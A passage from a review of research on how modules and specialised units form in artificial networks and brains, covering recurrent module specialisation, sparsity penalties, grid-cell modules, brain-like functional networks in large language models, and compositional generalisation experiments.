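Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modules specialise. They built networks from two recurrent modules, each densely connected internally, and set p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. In the main experiment, each module saw an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

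The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, is the fraction of connections that fall inside modules minus the fraction expected if the same connections were shuffled. For these networks it is

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the modules become isolated. Each module had 25 units, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction. With p = 0.1, about 62 of these exist and Q is 0.41, which would normally count as highly modular. But the modules were weakly specialised at such values, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5.

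Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new readout to identify each digit from one module's activity, they silenced one module after training a readout on both, and they measured how similar a module's activity was when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. The three measures gave broadly similar results. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used modules of 100 units. In that version, two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules existed.

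Like other decoders, these measures can detect information that a module doesn't use. A module that receives the other module's digit along with the useful bit would count as less specialised, even if it ignored the digit. The results therefore show that modest separation between modules doesn't keep their information separate, but they are weaker evidence that both modules perform the same computation.

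The 2025 study also tested which conditions produce specialisation. Reducing the number of units or connections increased it, since a small module may be unable to recognise both digits. Module size mattered most when both modules received both images, while the number of connections between modules mattered most when each received only one. A shared readout also increased specialisation, because with separate readouts one module often made all the decisions and therefore had to recognise both digits.

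Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one was then usually enough to identify the other. This seems to conflict with the theory of range independence, in which correlation does not prevent specialisation as long as every combination still occurs. But the theory is about single cells in the best possible code, while Béna and Goodman measured whole modules after ordinary training, in networks with no energy cost. Adding an activity penalty to those networks would show whether the modules stay specialised despite the correlation.

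Specialisation also changed within a trial. It fell as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections. When the images were noisy, it kept falling, presumably because the modules continued to benefit from new information. When the digits appeared at different times, a module whose own digit hadn't yet appeared temporarily specialised in the other module's digit. These changes are another reason to measure specialisation separately for each period of a trial, as Driscoll and colleagues did.

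### Sparse connections and parts that can be recombined

A wiring penalty discourages long connections, but it also reduces the total number of connections. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* examines the second effect by penalising all connections equally. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), where the inputs a and b were strings of seven binary digits.

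Their usual penalty was proportional to the size of each weight, |w|, which favours sparse networks more than the common penalty on w² does. One weight of 1 and two weights of 0.5 have the same total size, but the squared penalty is 1 for the single weight and only 0.5 for the pair, so it favours spreading a computation over more connections. The squared penalty also has little effect on weights that are already small, so it rarely reduces them to zero.

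To find the part of a network responsible for a rule, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the output for that rule changed. They kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of those in each layer, then removed all the others at once. Each part is a set of connections, so the same unit may belong to several parts.

Without a penalty, the parts contained about a quarter of all the weights and performed their rules imperfectly. With a strong penalty, they were much smaller and performed nearly as well as the whole network. A specialisation score ranges from 0, if the important weights matter equally for all five rules, to 1, if each matters for only one. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained mostly shared across the rules. Replacing the penalty with one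 on squared weights produced larger, less accurate and less specialised parts.

The parts performed worse on other rules, as one would expect of modules, but the method partly causes this. Each rule had its own output units, so the connections to the other rules' outputs can't affect the rule being tested. The method therefore removes them, which would impair the other rules even if all the rules shared the hidden layers entirely. The smaller size of the parts and the scores within the hidden layers are better evidence that the penalty reorganised the computation.

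The researchers then tried to build the rule a(a + b) from parts for simpler rules. In one version, they used the part for addition to compute a + b, rounded its output to binary digits, and fed both the result and a into the part for multiplication. In the other, they computed a² and ab separately and fed both into the part for addition. Neither version required retraining, and with strong penalties both performed at least as well on that rule as the original network.

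Recombination also worked without a sparsity penalty, though the parts were larger and more diffuse. Sparsity therefore makes the reusable parts easier to isolate, but isn't necessary for reuse. The researchers chose the order of the steps and passed results from one part to the next themselves, so the experiment shows that the network contains parts that can be composed, but not that it can compose them on its own.

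Noise is another possible reason for sparse, modular connections. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) derive a regularisation penalty from Poisson noise, which grows with a cell's activity, and report that the resulting modularity improves robustness and compositional generalisation. Noise and limited energy both make high activity undesirable in brains, so it may be hard to tell from recordings which of them shaped a neural code.

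### Modules that form without learning a task

The modules in these simulations appeared while networks learned tasks. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) proposes that some modules in the brain form earlier, through interactions between cells during development. Its main example is again grid cells, which are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share the same period, which is the distance between a cell's neighbouring firing locations. The period jumps from one module to the next along the entorhinal cortex, but many other properties of the cells change only gradually.

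In standard models of a single grid module, nearby cells inhibit one another, which produces a regular pattern of active and inactive patches. The width of the inhibition sets the pattern's period. When Khona and colleagues made the width change gradually along a simulated strip of cortex, the period also changed gradually and no modules formed. When they added a second interaction that was slightly wider than the first but had the same width everywhere, the strip divided into modules with abrupt jumps in period. When the second interaction was narrower than the first, the modules did not form properly and the period varied in a sawtooth pattern.

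The network amplifies some periods more than others, and its activity takes on the period it amplifies most. A graph of amplification against spatial frequency has one broad peak for the graded interaction, and the frequency of this peak changes smoothly from one end of the strip to the other. The fixed interaction adds a series of narrow peaks that stay at the same frequencies. As the broad peak shifts, the highest point of the combined graph stays on one narrow peak for a while, then jumps to the next. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection.

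The narrow peaks are evenly spaced, which leads to a precise prediction for the periods λ of neighbouring modules:

λ_m/λ_(m+1) = (m + 1 + φ/2π)/(m + φ/2π)

Here m is a whole number that labels the module, and φ depends on the shape of the fixed interaction. If φ is 0, the ratios are simple fractions such as 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. One animal had modules with periods of 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 centimetres, giving ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25, very close to these fractions. The researchers chose the value of φ that fitted best, so the agreement is less impressive than if the model had no adjustable parameters. Averaged over modules and values of φ, the model predicts a ratio of 1.37, compared with about 1.42 across animals.

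*A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) had also obtained modules from a smooth change in inhibition, but it added excitatory connections along the strip. In that model, the ratio between the periods of successive modules is constant, whereas in the newer peak selection model it falls as the periods get shorter. Recordings of four or more modules from many animals could distinguish the two. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, peak selection also predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the boundary between modules.

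These modules also work independently, although the connections across a boundary are as continuous as those inside a module. When Khona and colleagues gave all the modules the same signal about the animal's speed, each updated its pattern separately. Silencing a module for 50 milliseconds didn't disturb its neighbours, and the module recovered almost immediately afterwards. The modules formed without training, so functional modules don't have to result from the demands of a task.

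Dorrell and colleagues explain the same modules by energy efficiency, because representing grids with separate cells takes less energy when their frequencies aren't multiples of one another. Both explanations could be correct, since development might produce an arrangement that evolution favoured because it saves energy. They are compatible for neighbouring modules, where the ratios are fractions such as 3/2. But modules two steps apart can have a ratio of 3/2 × 4/3 = 2, and in the animal above, the first and third periods differ by a factor of 2.03. At exactly 2, the energy theory predicts mixed cells for simple oscillations. This prediction would have to be calculated for two-dimensional grids, which can also differ in orientation, before it could count against either explanation.

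## Large models compared with the brain's functional areas

Training a large language model involves few of the penalties that made units specialise in smaller networks. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text, and this objective doesn't penalise units for being active. Yet large models can do many things that neuroscientists associate with particular areas of the human brain, such as arithmetic and inferring what someone believes. Several research groups have therefore tested whether the models divide these abilities among their units as the brain divides them among its areas.

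### Four networks in the human brain

Most evidence about these areas comes from fMRI, a brain scan that measures neural activity indirectly by detecting changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that typically contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. To find the voxels involved in an ability, researchers use a localiser, a pair of conditions that are as similar as possible except that one relies more on that ability. Voxels that respond more strongly in that condition count as part of the network.

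| Network | Main locations | Typical localiser contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Left frontal and temporal areas | Sentences against lists of non-words |
| Multiple-demand (includes formal reasoning) | Frontal and parietal areas on both sides | Hard against easy versions of a task |
| Theory of mind (social reasoning) | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the midline | Stories about false beliefs against stories about outdated photographs |
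| Intuitive physics | Frontal and parietal areas | Judging where a tower of blocks will fall against judging its colours |

The language network responds only weakly to arithmetic or music. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, also cite evidence that people with brain damage confined to this network have serious trouble with language but can mostly still calculate, reason and infer what others are thinking. The multiple-demand network takes part in many difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code.

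Some of the boundaries are less clear. When Jason Fischer and three co-authors identified the physics network in 2016, they found that it partly overlapped the multiple-demand network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the standard account of the language network is also disputed. Some critics think it relies too heavily on fMRI, and others question whether language can be separated from its uses.

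### Applying a brain localiser to a language model

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localiser to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the activity of the units at the output of every transformer block. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) has about 131,000 of these units. The researchers ranked the units by how reliably they were more active for sentences than for non-word strings, and treated the top-ranked units as the model's language network.

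Like the human network, these units responded most to ordinary sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with non-words in place of the content words, and least to scrambled non-words. They also resembled it in responding less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. In ten models, silencing the most selective 0.125% of units substantially lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while silencing the same number of random units had little effect. With the most selective 1% silenced, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

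Using localisers, AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models and units specialised for social inference in only four.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the ablations isolate language. Setting a unit to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, which can harm performance whatever the unit does. A few units also have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even small errors in them can ruin a model. Random samples would rarely include these units, so if the localiser selects them, silencing them would look like damage to language.

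This objection is a little too strong. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units by a t-value, which divides the difference between conditions by its variability, so a unit can't score highly just by being very active. But a very active unit that also distinguishes sentences from non-words would still be selected, and silencing it could cause general damage. The damage was at least uneven, since silencing the units impaired judgements of grammaticality far more than performance on two tests of inference.

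### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which covers grammar and word meaning, from functional competence, which includes reasoning, world knowledge and understanding other people. Hanna and colleagues tested whether five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters separate the two. They used five formal tasks, such as continuing "the keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming the capital of France.

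For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform the task when everything outside it carries misleading information. To test a circuit for verb agreement, they ran the model on "the keys on the cabinet", but gave every connection outside the circuit the signal it would carry for "the key on the cabinet". The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅)/(m − m_∅)

where m is the full model's score, m_C is the circuit's score and m_∅ is the score when the whole model processes the misleading sentence. A circuit with F = 1 does as well as the full model. Hanna and colleagues added connections in order of their estimated importance until F reached 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement needed only 0.7% of a model's connections, while one for remembering the colours of objects needed 3%.

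The researchers first compared circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The models therefore showed little sign of a single network for all formal tasks, whereas the human language network responds about equally to grammar and word meaning.

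The researchers then tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. These values are all low, but consistent enough that a clustering algorithm placed the formal tasks in their own group. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of single units instead of connections. The performance and overlap comparisons may disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends mostly on the important ones.

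More closely related tasks may share more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units across types of agreement, such as that between a verb and its subject.

### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Functional competence combines abilities that depend on different brain networks, so Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) divided it further in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks.

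Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two similar problems with different answers:

| Domain | Original problem | Alternative problem | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The actresses… | The actress… | stand / stands |
| Formal | 132 − 129 = | 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical | A hollow rubber duck in a bath | A heavy iron chain in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social | Ali has won a competition | Ali has lost a competition | joyful / sad |

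To find the units that matter for a task, researchers could replace one unit's activity on the original problem with its activity on the alternative, see how much the answer changes, and repeat this for every unit. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units of the relevant kind, so this would take too long. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

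1. Run the model on both problems and record every unit's activity, z.
2. Calculate L, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer.
3. Calculate the gradient ∂L/∂z for each unit, which is how fast L would change if that unit's activity rose slightly.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference in the unit's activity between the two problems.

The result for unit i is

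attribution_i = (z_i,original − z_i,alternative) · ∂L/∂z_i

Suppose a unit's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and that raising it by 1 would increase the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution is zero if the unit responds equally to both nouns or has no influence on the verb. The method assumes that a unit's effect is proportional to the change in its activity, so it is less accurate when this isn't the case.

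The researchers calculated these scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over all the pairs in a task. They examined only units in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, not the attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of units with the highest positive scores.

Overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top units, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random sets of this size would share well under 1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more top units than expected by chance.

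Still, a clustering algorithm recovered the four domains almost completely from the overlaps, and the pattern was similar in all six models. The four sets of units were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though some language units were also in early layers. These modules are therefore intermingled, unlike the brain's networks, which occupy different areas.

### Disrupting one domain at a time

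Han and colleagues then disrupted the top units for one task while the model performed another, by replacing the units' activity with the values it would have had on the alternative version of the second task. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Drop after disrupting units for another task in the domain | Average drop in other domains after disrupting this domain's units | Drop in this domain after disrupting other domains' units |
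|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is by far the most separate domain. Social reasoning is the least separate, because units for other domains affect social tasks almost half as much as units for other social tasks do. Social tasks overlapped more with one another than with other tasks, but neither social comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

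In a demonstration with one model, the researchers silenced the top 5% of units for either language or physical reasoning, then asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors when the language units were silenced, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when the physical reasoning units were silenced.

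The figures in the table come from a severe intervention, since activity from the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Han and colleagues also replaced each unit's activity with its average, which removes information without pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The drops within each domain were then only 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. Drops across domains were 1 point or less, so the effects were still selective, but the model kept most of each ability. Either other units can compensate, or these units mainly convey which answer is correct.

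### Could the tasks themselves produce the four groups?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so their units might overlap for that reason alone. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their wording was. Grouping the tasks by shared units scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains. The highest score for wording was 0.39, from a measure that compares the meanings of whole sentences.

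For every measure, being in the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for similar wording. The effect was only 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence-based measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others, so similar meaning seems to explain part of the pattern.

Another control used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It answered both problems in a pair correctly 77% of the time in language, but at most 9% of the time in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both problems. Overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them, but this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that the data and method don't automatically produce the separation between kinds of reasoning. However, GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the main models, so either ability or size could explain the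 difference. Testing one large model at several points in its training would be more informative.

Neither control accounts for the kind of answer a task requires. Han and colleagues measured each unit's influence, just before the answer, on the choice between two answers. This method favours units that promote particular kinds of answer. All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and five of the eight language tasks depend on singular and plural forms, so tasks in the same domain may share units because their answers are similar. The GPT-2 results can't rule out this explanation, because a model that gives the same answer to both problems needs few units that switch between answers. Similar answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since arithmetic and code tasks shared many units even though some of the code tasks have words as answers. Asking yes-or-no questions in every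 domain would be a simple test.

The comparison with the brain is also indirect. Many of the 46 tasks have never been used in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned them to domains according to what each brain network generally does. They kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time. This suits a study of how models succeed, but the results may not apply to problems that are difficult for them. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the current frontier models, which may be organised differently.

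Overlap also depends on how many units researchers include. When Han and colleagues included the top 5% of units, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, and they also include more units that serve many tasks. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little difference in overlap, since their circuits made of single units were much larger. Both results fit a model in which a small number of specialised units work alongside a large shared system. Han and colleagues go further and suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

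### Faces, objects, content and style

Earlier work on vision had found a brain-like division in trained networks. Part of the human visual cortex responds mainly to faces, and in 2022 Katharina Dobs and three co-authors used artificial networks to investigate why. *A tale of two lexica* describes how they trained one network to categorise faces and another with the same architecture to categorise objects. Each performed worse at the other's task. Dobs's team also trained networks on both tasks, and Han and colleagues report that these divided into separate subnetworks for faces and objects without any instruction to do so.

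Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that networks optimised to recognise both faces and objects developed a humanlike tendency to see faces in inanimate things. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to predict activity in single visual areas. The network fitted to the face area identified faces better than those fitted to other areas, and better than a network trained directly on a task.

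Every image has both content (the objects and their layout) and style (colours, textures and artistic technique). Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for content and style in trained vision models. They redrew 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles, then fitted a map that divided a model's activity into two main blocks. The fitting moved images with the same content closer together in one block and images with the same style closer together in the other.

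They tested the maps on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or content. The table gives the ratio of matches in the intended block to matches in the other block for a transformer called Swin-Base. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Map | Style matches | Content matches |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
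| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Content and style are separated along directions that combine many units, but almost not at all in single units. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1 even for the linear map, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The maps also worked on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The content block grouped these images by outline, and the style block grouped them by texture. In the ResNet models, style was hard to isolate with any of the maps.

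Saha and colleagues next used each block to predict fMRI responses from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. They fitted an encoding model, which predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the block's activities. The style block predicted responses better in early visual areas, which process local features such as texture, while the content block did better in later areas associated with recognising objects.

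Saha and colleagues used ablation only in recurrent networks, not in these tests. The tests show that a linear map can separate content from style, but not that the vision models use the two separately. Researchers could test this by removing the content block and checking whether a model can still judge texture.

### Syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same method to syntax and meaning in small language models. For each sentence, they needed a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical structure but different content. They fitted the maps on 3,900 sentences and tested them on 627 others, with 70 variants of each kind per test sentence.

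To score syntax, they measure how accurately each block finds sentences with matching structure. The score is the syntax block's accuracy minus the meaning block's, divided by the syntax block's. It is 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the syntax block succeeds. The score for meaning works the same way. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, both scores were 0 for separate units. A rotation raised them to 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a bounded linear map raised them to 0.95 and 0.79.

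The syntax block's score may reflect a pattern of shared words as well as abstract structure. Saha and colleagues report that sentences with matching structure rarely had the same token in the same position, but several of their printed examples share "through", "their" and "when".

Extensive research in people has not found a reliable separation between syntax and meaning in single voxels. This doesn't contradict the result from language models, because a voxel is more like a single unit than a subspace, and single units in GPT-2 XL didn't separate the two either. A voxel also combines the activity of so many neurons that specialised cells could go undetected. If the brain mixes syntax and meaning the way the rotated toy code mixes shape and colour, every voxel could respond to both even though syntax and meaning each have their own direction in population activity.

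The fMRI data that Saha and colleagues used, recorded while people read the 627 test sentences, don't settle whether such directions exist. The meaning block predicted activity in the language areas better than the syntax block did, and the model's full activity predicted it best. A brain with separate subspaces could produce this result, but so could one that mixes syntax and meaning inseparably and responds more strongly to meaning. A better test would be to train a decoder to recognise a grammatical structure in sentences about one topic, then apply it to sentences about another. Electrodes placed in the brain for medical reasons could record brain activity for this test in more detail than fMRI.

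### Models built or tuned as experts

Some researchers build brain-like divisions into a model instead of looking for them afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of several expert subnetworks. In 2026, Badr AlKhamissi and five co-authors presented a model whose experts have specialities based on brain networks. According to Han and colleagues, this design preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. The designers chose the specialities, so the model isn't evidence that modules form by themselves, but the result suggests that separating abilities in this way need not make a model worse.

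In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned whole models into experts. They specialised three ordinary language models in six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. For each domain, they either instructed the model to focus on it or trained the model further on relevant text (fine-tuning). They then used encoding models to predict fMRI activity in 62 people who listened to stories or read short passages.

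For each domain's brain region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. The matching experts ranked better than the chance average of 3.5 in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. The advantage was usually modest. Averaged over all 62 people, it was between 0.17 and 0.49 ranks for each model and method. The largest advantage, 1.56 ranks, came from a dataset with only three participants.

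Control models suggest that the match with brain regions comes from the subject matter. Fine-tuning on text in odd styles, such as pirate English, changed the models' predictions much more than the cognitive training did, but these changes didn't match the brain regions. A stricter control gave a model a list of words from a domain without instructing it to act as an expert. Models instructed to act as experts matched their regions better than models given word lists in seven of nine comparisons, so vocabulary may explain part of the effect.

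Specialising a model shifted its accuracy in predicting brain activity between regions, but hardly changed the average across the whole brain. In the largest dataset, this average rose by 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was significant.

Instructing a model worked about as well as fine-tuning it, even though an instruction doesn't change the model's weights. Sourati and colleagues conclude that specialisation strengthens a structure that the model already has. But they compared whole models and didn't look for separate groups of units or subspaces inside them. The same units could represent every domain, with the instruction changing only how active they are. A study could connect the two lines of work by disrupting the social reasoning units that Han and colleagues identified and checking whether the social expert then loses its advantage in the matching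 brain region.

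## Tests on new combinations in people and networks

A language model with separate units for grammar and physics could still fail when a task combines the two in an unfamiliar way. Researchers study whether compositional representations produce compositional generalisation by training people or networks on some combinations of parts and testing them on others. Much of this work responds to an argument Fodor and Pylyshyn published in 1988.

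### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against neural networks as models of the mind has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it always holds. Showing that it could hold is not enough.
3. Symbolic systems explain it. They build thoughts by rules that apply to any part of the right type, so a system that can build one of these sentences can build the other.
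4. Neural networks don't explain it. Depending on its connections and training, a network may respond correctly to one sentence and not to the other.

They concluded that the mind is a symbolic system. If a network had structured representations and rules that operate on them, they would regard it as the hardware that runs a symbolic system.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, describe two main replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics deny that human thought is as systematic and rule-like as the pair assumed. Others argue that networks can be much more systematic with a more sophisticated architecture. Smolensky's tensor products, for example, give a network separate codes for roles and fillers, so it can represent "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" with the same parts. Fodor objected that such a code can't explain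 why all human minds are systematic, because a network that can use it doesn't have to. But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a symbolic grammar that accepts the first sentence but not the second.

Experiments can measure how systematic people are and show which kinds of training and architecture make networks as systematic as people, but they can't settle what an architecture guarantees.

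### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) gave people and networks the same 64 tasks. Each task combines one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. For instance, the rules "both", "red" and "left index" mean pressing with the left index finger if both stimuli are red. Participants practised four tasks that together used each rule once, then performed practised and new tasks in a brain scanner.

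Participants were right 87.7% of the time on practised tasks and 84.2% on new ones, where guessing would give 25%. They did slightly better on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task than on those that shared only one (84.9% against 83.5%). Accuracy therefore fell only slightly when familiar rules appeared in new combinations, although participants had known what "both" and "red" mean since childhood.

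In many brain regions, changing one rule shifted the activity in a similar direction whatever the other two rules were. Where this effect was significant, the average parallelism score was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These scores are far below 1, but noise in fMRI data lowers them, so the underlying codes may be more parallel than they look.

Ito and colleagues then pretrained small feedforward networks to give them some of the knowledge that people bring to the experiment. One form of pretraining taught single rules, such as which output "left index" refers to. Another taught pairs of rules, such as a sensory rule with a motor rule. The table shows accuracy on full tasks the networks had never been trained on.

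| Pretraining | Before training on any full task | After training on four full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |

Networks that had learned only single rules did little better than chance on full tasks until they had some practice with them. Networks that had practised combining two rules could often combine three. Networks given both kinds of pretraining reached 92% accuracy before practising any full task.

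The parallelism score of the codes in the hidden layers also rose during pretraining, together with accuracy on the full tasks (correlation 0.88). This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because most things that improve during training are correlated. When the researchers added single rules to the training on pairs, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points but the parallelism score did not rise significantly. Parallel codes may be necessary for this kind of generalisation, but something else must have raised accuracy in that case.

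A network can also handle new combinations without pretraining if it trains on enough other combinations. After training on 60 of the 64 tasks, networks without pretraining were right 96% of the time on the other four. However, they needed up to 4.2 times as many examples as the pretrained networks, even counting the examples used in pretraining.

### The order of training

People in that experiment received their rules in words, but those in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) had to discover theirs. Participants saw a coloured shape and dragged a cartoon pirate to the place they thought it indicated. In the main version, one feature determined the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In each of 14 blocks, participants received feedback on nine cues and then had to place the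 other 16 without feedback.

Some participants trained on one row and one column of the grid, so only one feature changed at a time. Others trained on the two diagonals, where both features changed together. In a second experiment, everyone trained on a row and a column, either one after the other or in random order. The table gives the share of people and networks that generalised in the later blocks.

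| Training | People | Ordinary networks | Networks with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| Diagonals | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Row, then column | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Row and column in random order | 60% | 0% | 75% |

People did best when they could study one feature at a time. In another version of the task, where the features determined the distance from the centre and the angle around it, the same kinds of training helped, but less. The figures somewhat overstate people's performance, because Dekker and colleagues excluded 127 of 605 participants for not learning the training cues well enough. After training on the diagonals, ordinary networks generalised about as often as people, so the human advantage depends on having suitable examples.

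All the ordinary networks learned the nine training cues. They could move the pirate sideways, up and down, outwards or around the centre, and many combinations of these movements fit those nine cues. Only one combination also fits the other 16 cues, and ordinary training does not favour it over the others.

Dekker and colleagues added a set of gates that block every connection at first. The output is

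ẑ = (W ∘ g(U))·x

where x is the cue, W holds the ordinary weights, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The function g(U) is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Gates open through a Hebbian rule, between inputs and outputs that change at the same time. If the colour changes from one trial to the next and only the horizontal position changes with it, the gate between them opens, and the network can then learn the exact relationship. This produced human-like generalisation and most of the same effects of training order. The gated networks did much worse than people in the circular version with misaligned training, where only 14% generalised, compared with 70% of people.

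The gates work by comparing successive trials, which suggests that people may do so too. But the cues had only two features, so a learner could equally well have noticed which feature and position stayed the same. Cues with three features would distinguish these strategies.

There is also some direct evidence that people learn the rules separately. The best model for 38% of participants included a stage at which they had learned one dimension and were still guessing about the other. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023) reports a related effect of order for more complicated rules. When people could build a rule up from a simpler part, their later predictions matched the intended rule 45% of the time, compared with 23% for people who saw the material in the reverse order.

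### Adding brain patterns together

The pirate task was also the model for a brain-imaging experiment by Liang, Glitz and colleagues, published in *Neuron* in June 2026. They asked whether the brain's response to a new coloured shape can be predicted from its responses to familiar ones. If the brain composes by addition, the pattern for a new cyan crab should be close to a weighted sum of the patterns for cyan and for crab.

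This worked in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low on the inner side of the frontal lobes), the posterior parietal cortex and the primary visual cortex. The code in the prefrontal region was high-dimensional, which keeps individual colours and shapes easy to tell apart. In the parietal and visual regions, the code was low-dimensional and matched the layout of the locations on the screen.

The prefrontal result is better evidence that the brain combines the symbols themselves. A location is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical part, so any region that represents where the person intends to respond will have patterns that add up in this way, even if another region computed the answer. This could explain the map in the primary visual cortex, where abstract inference would be surprising.

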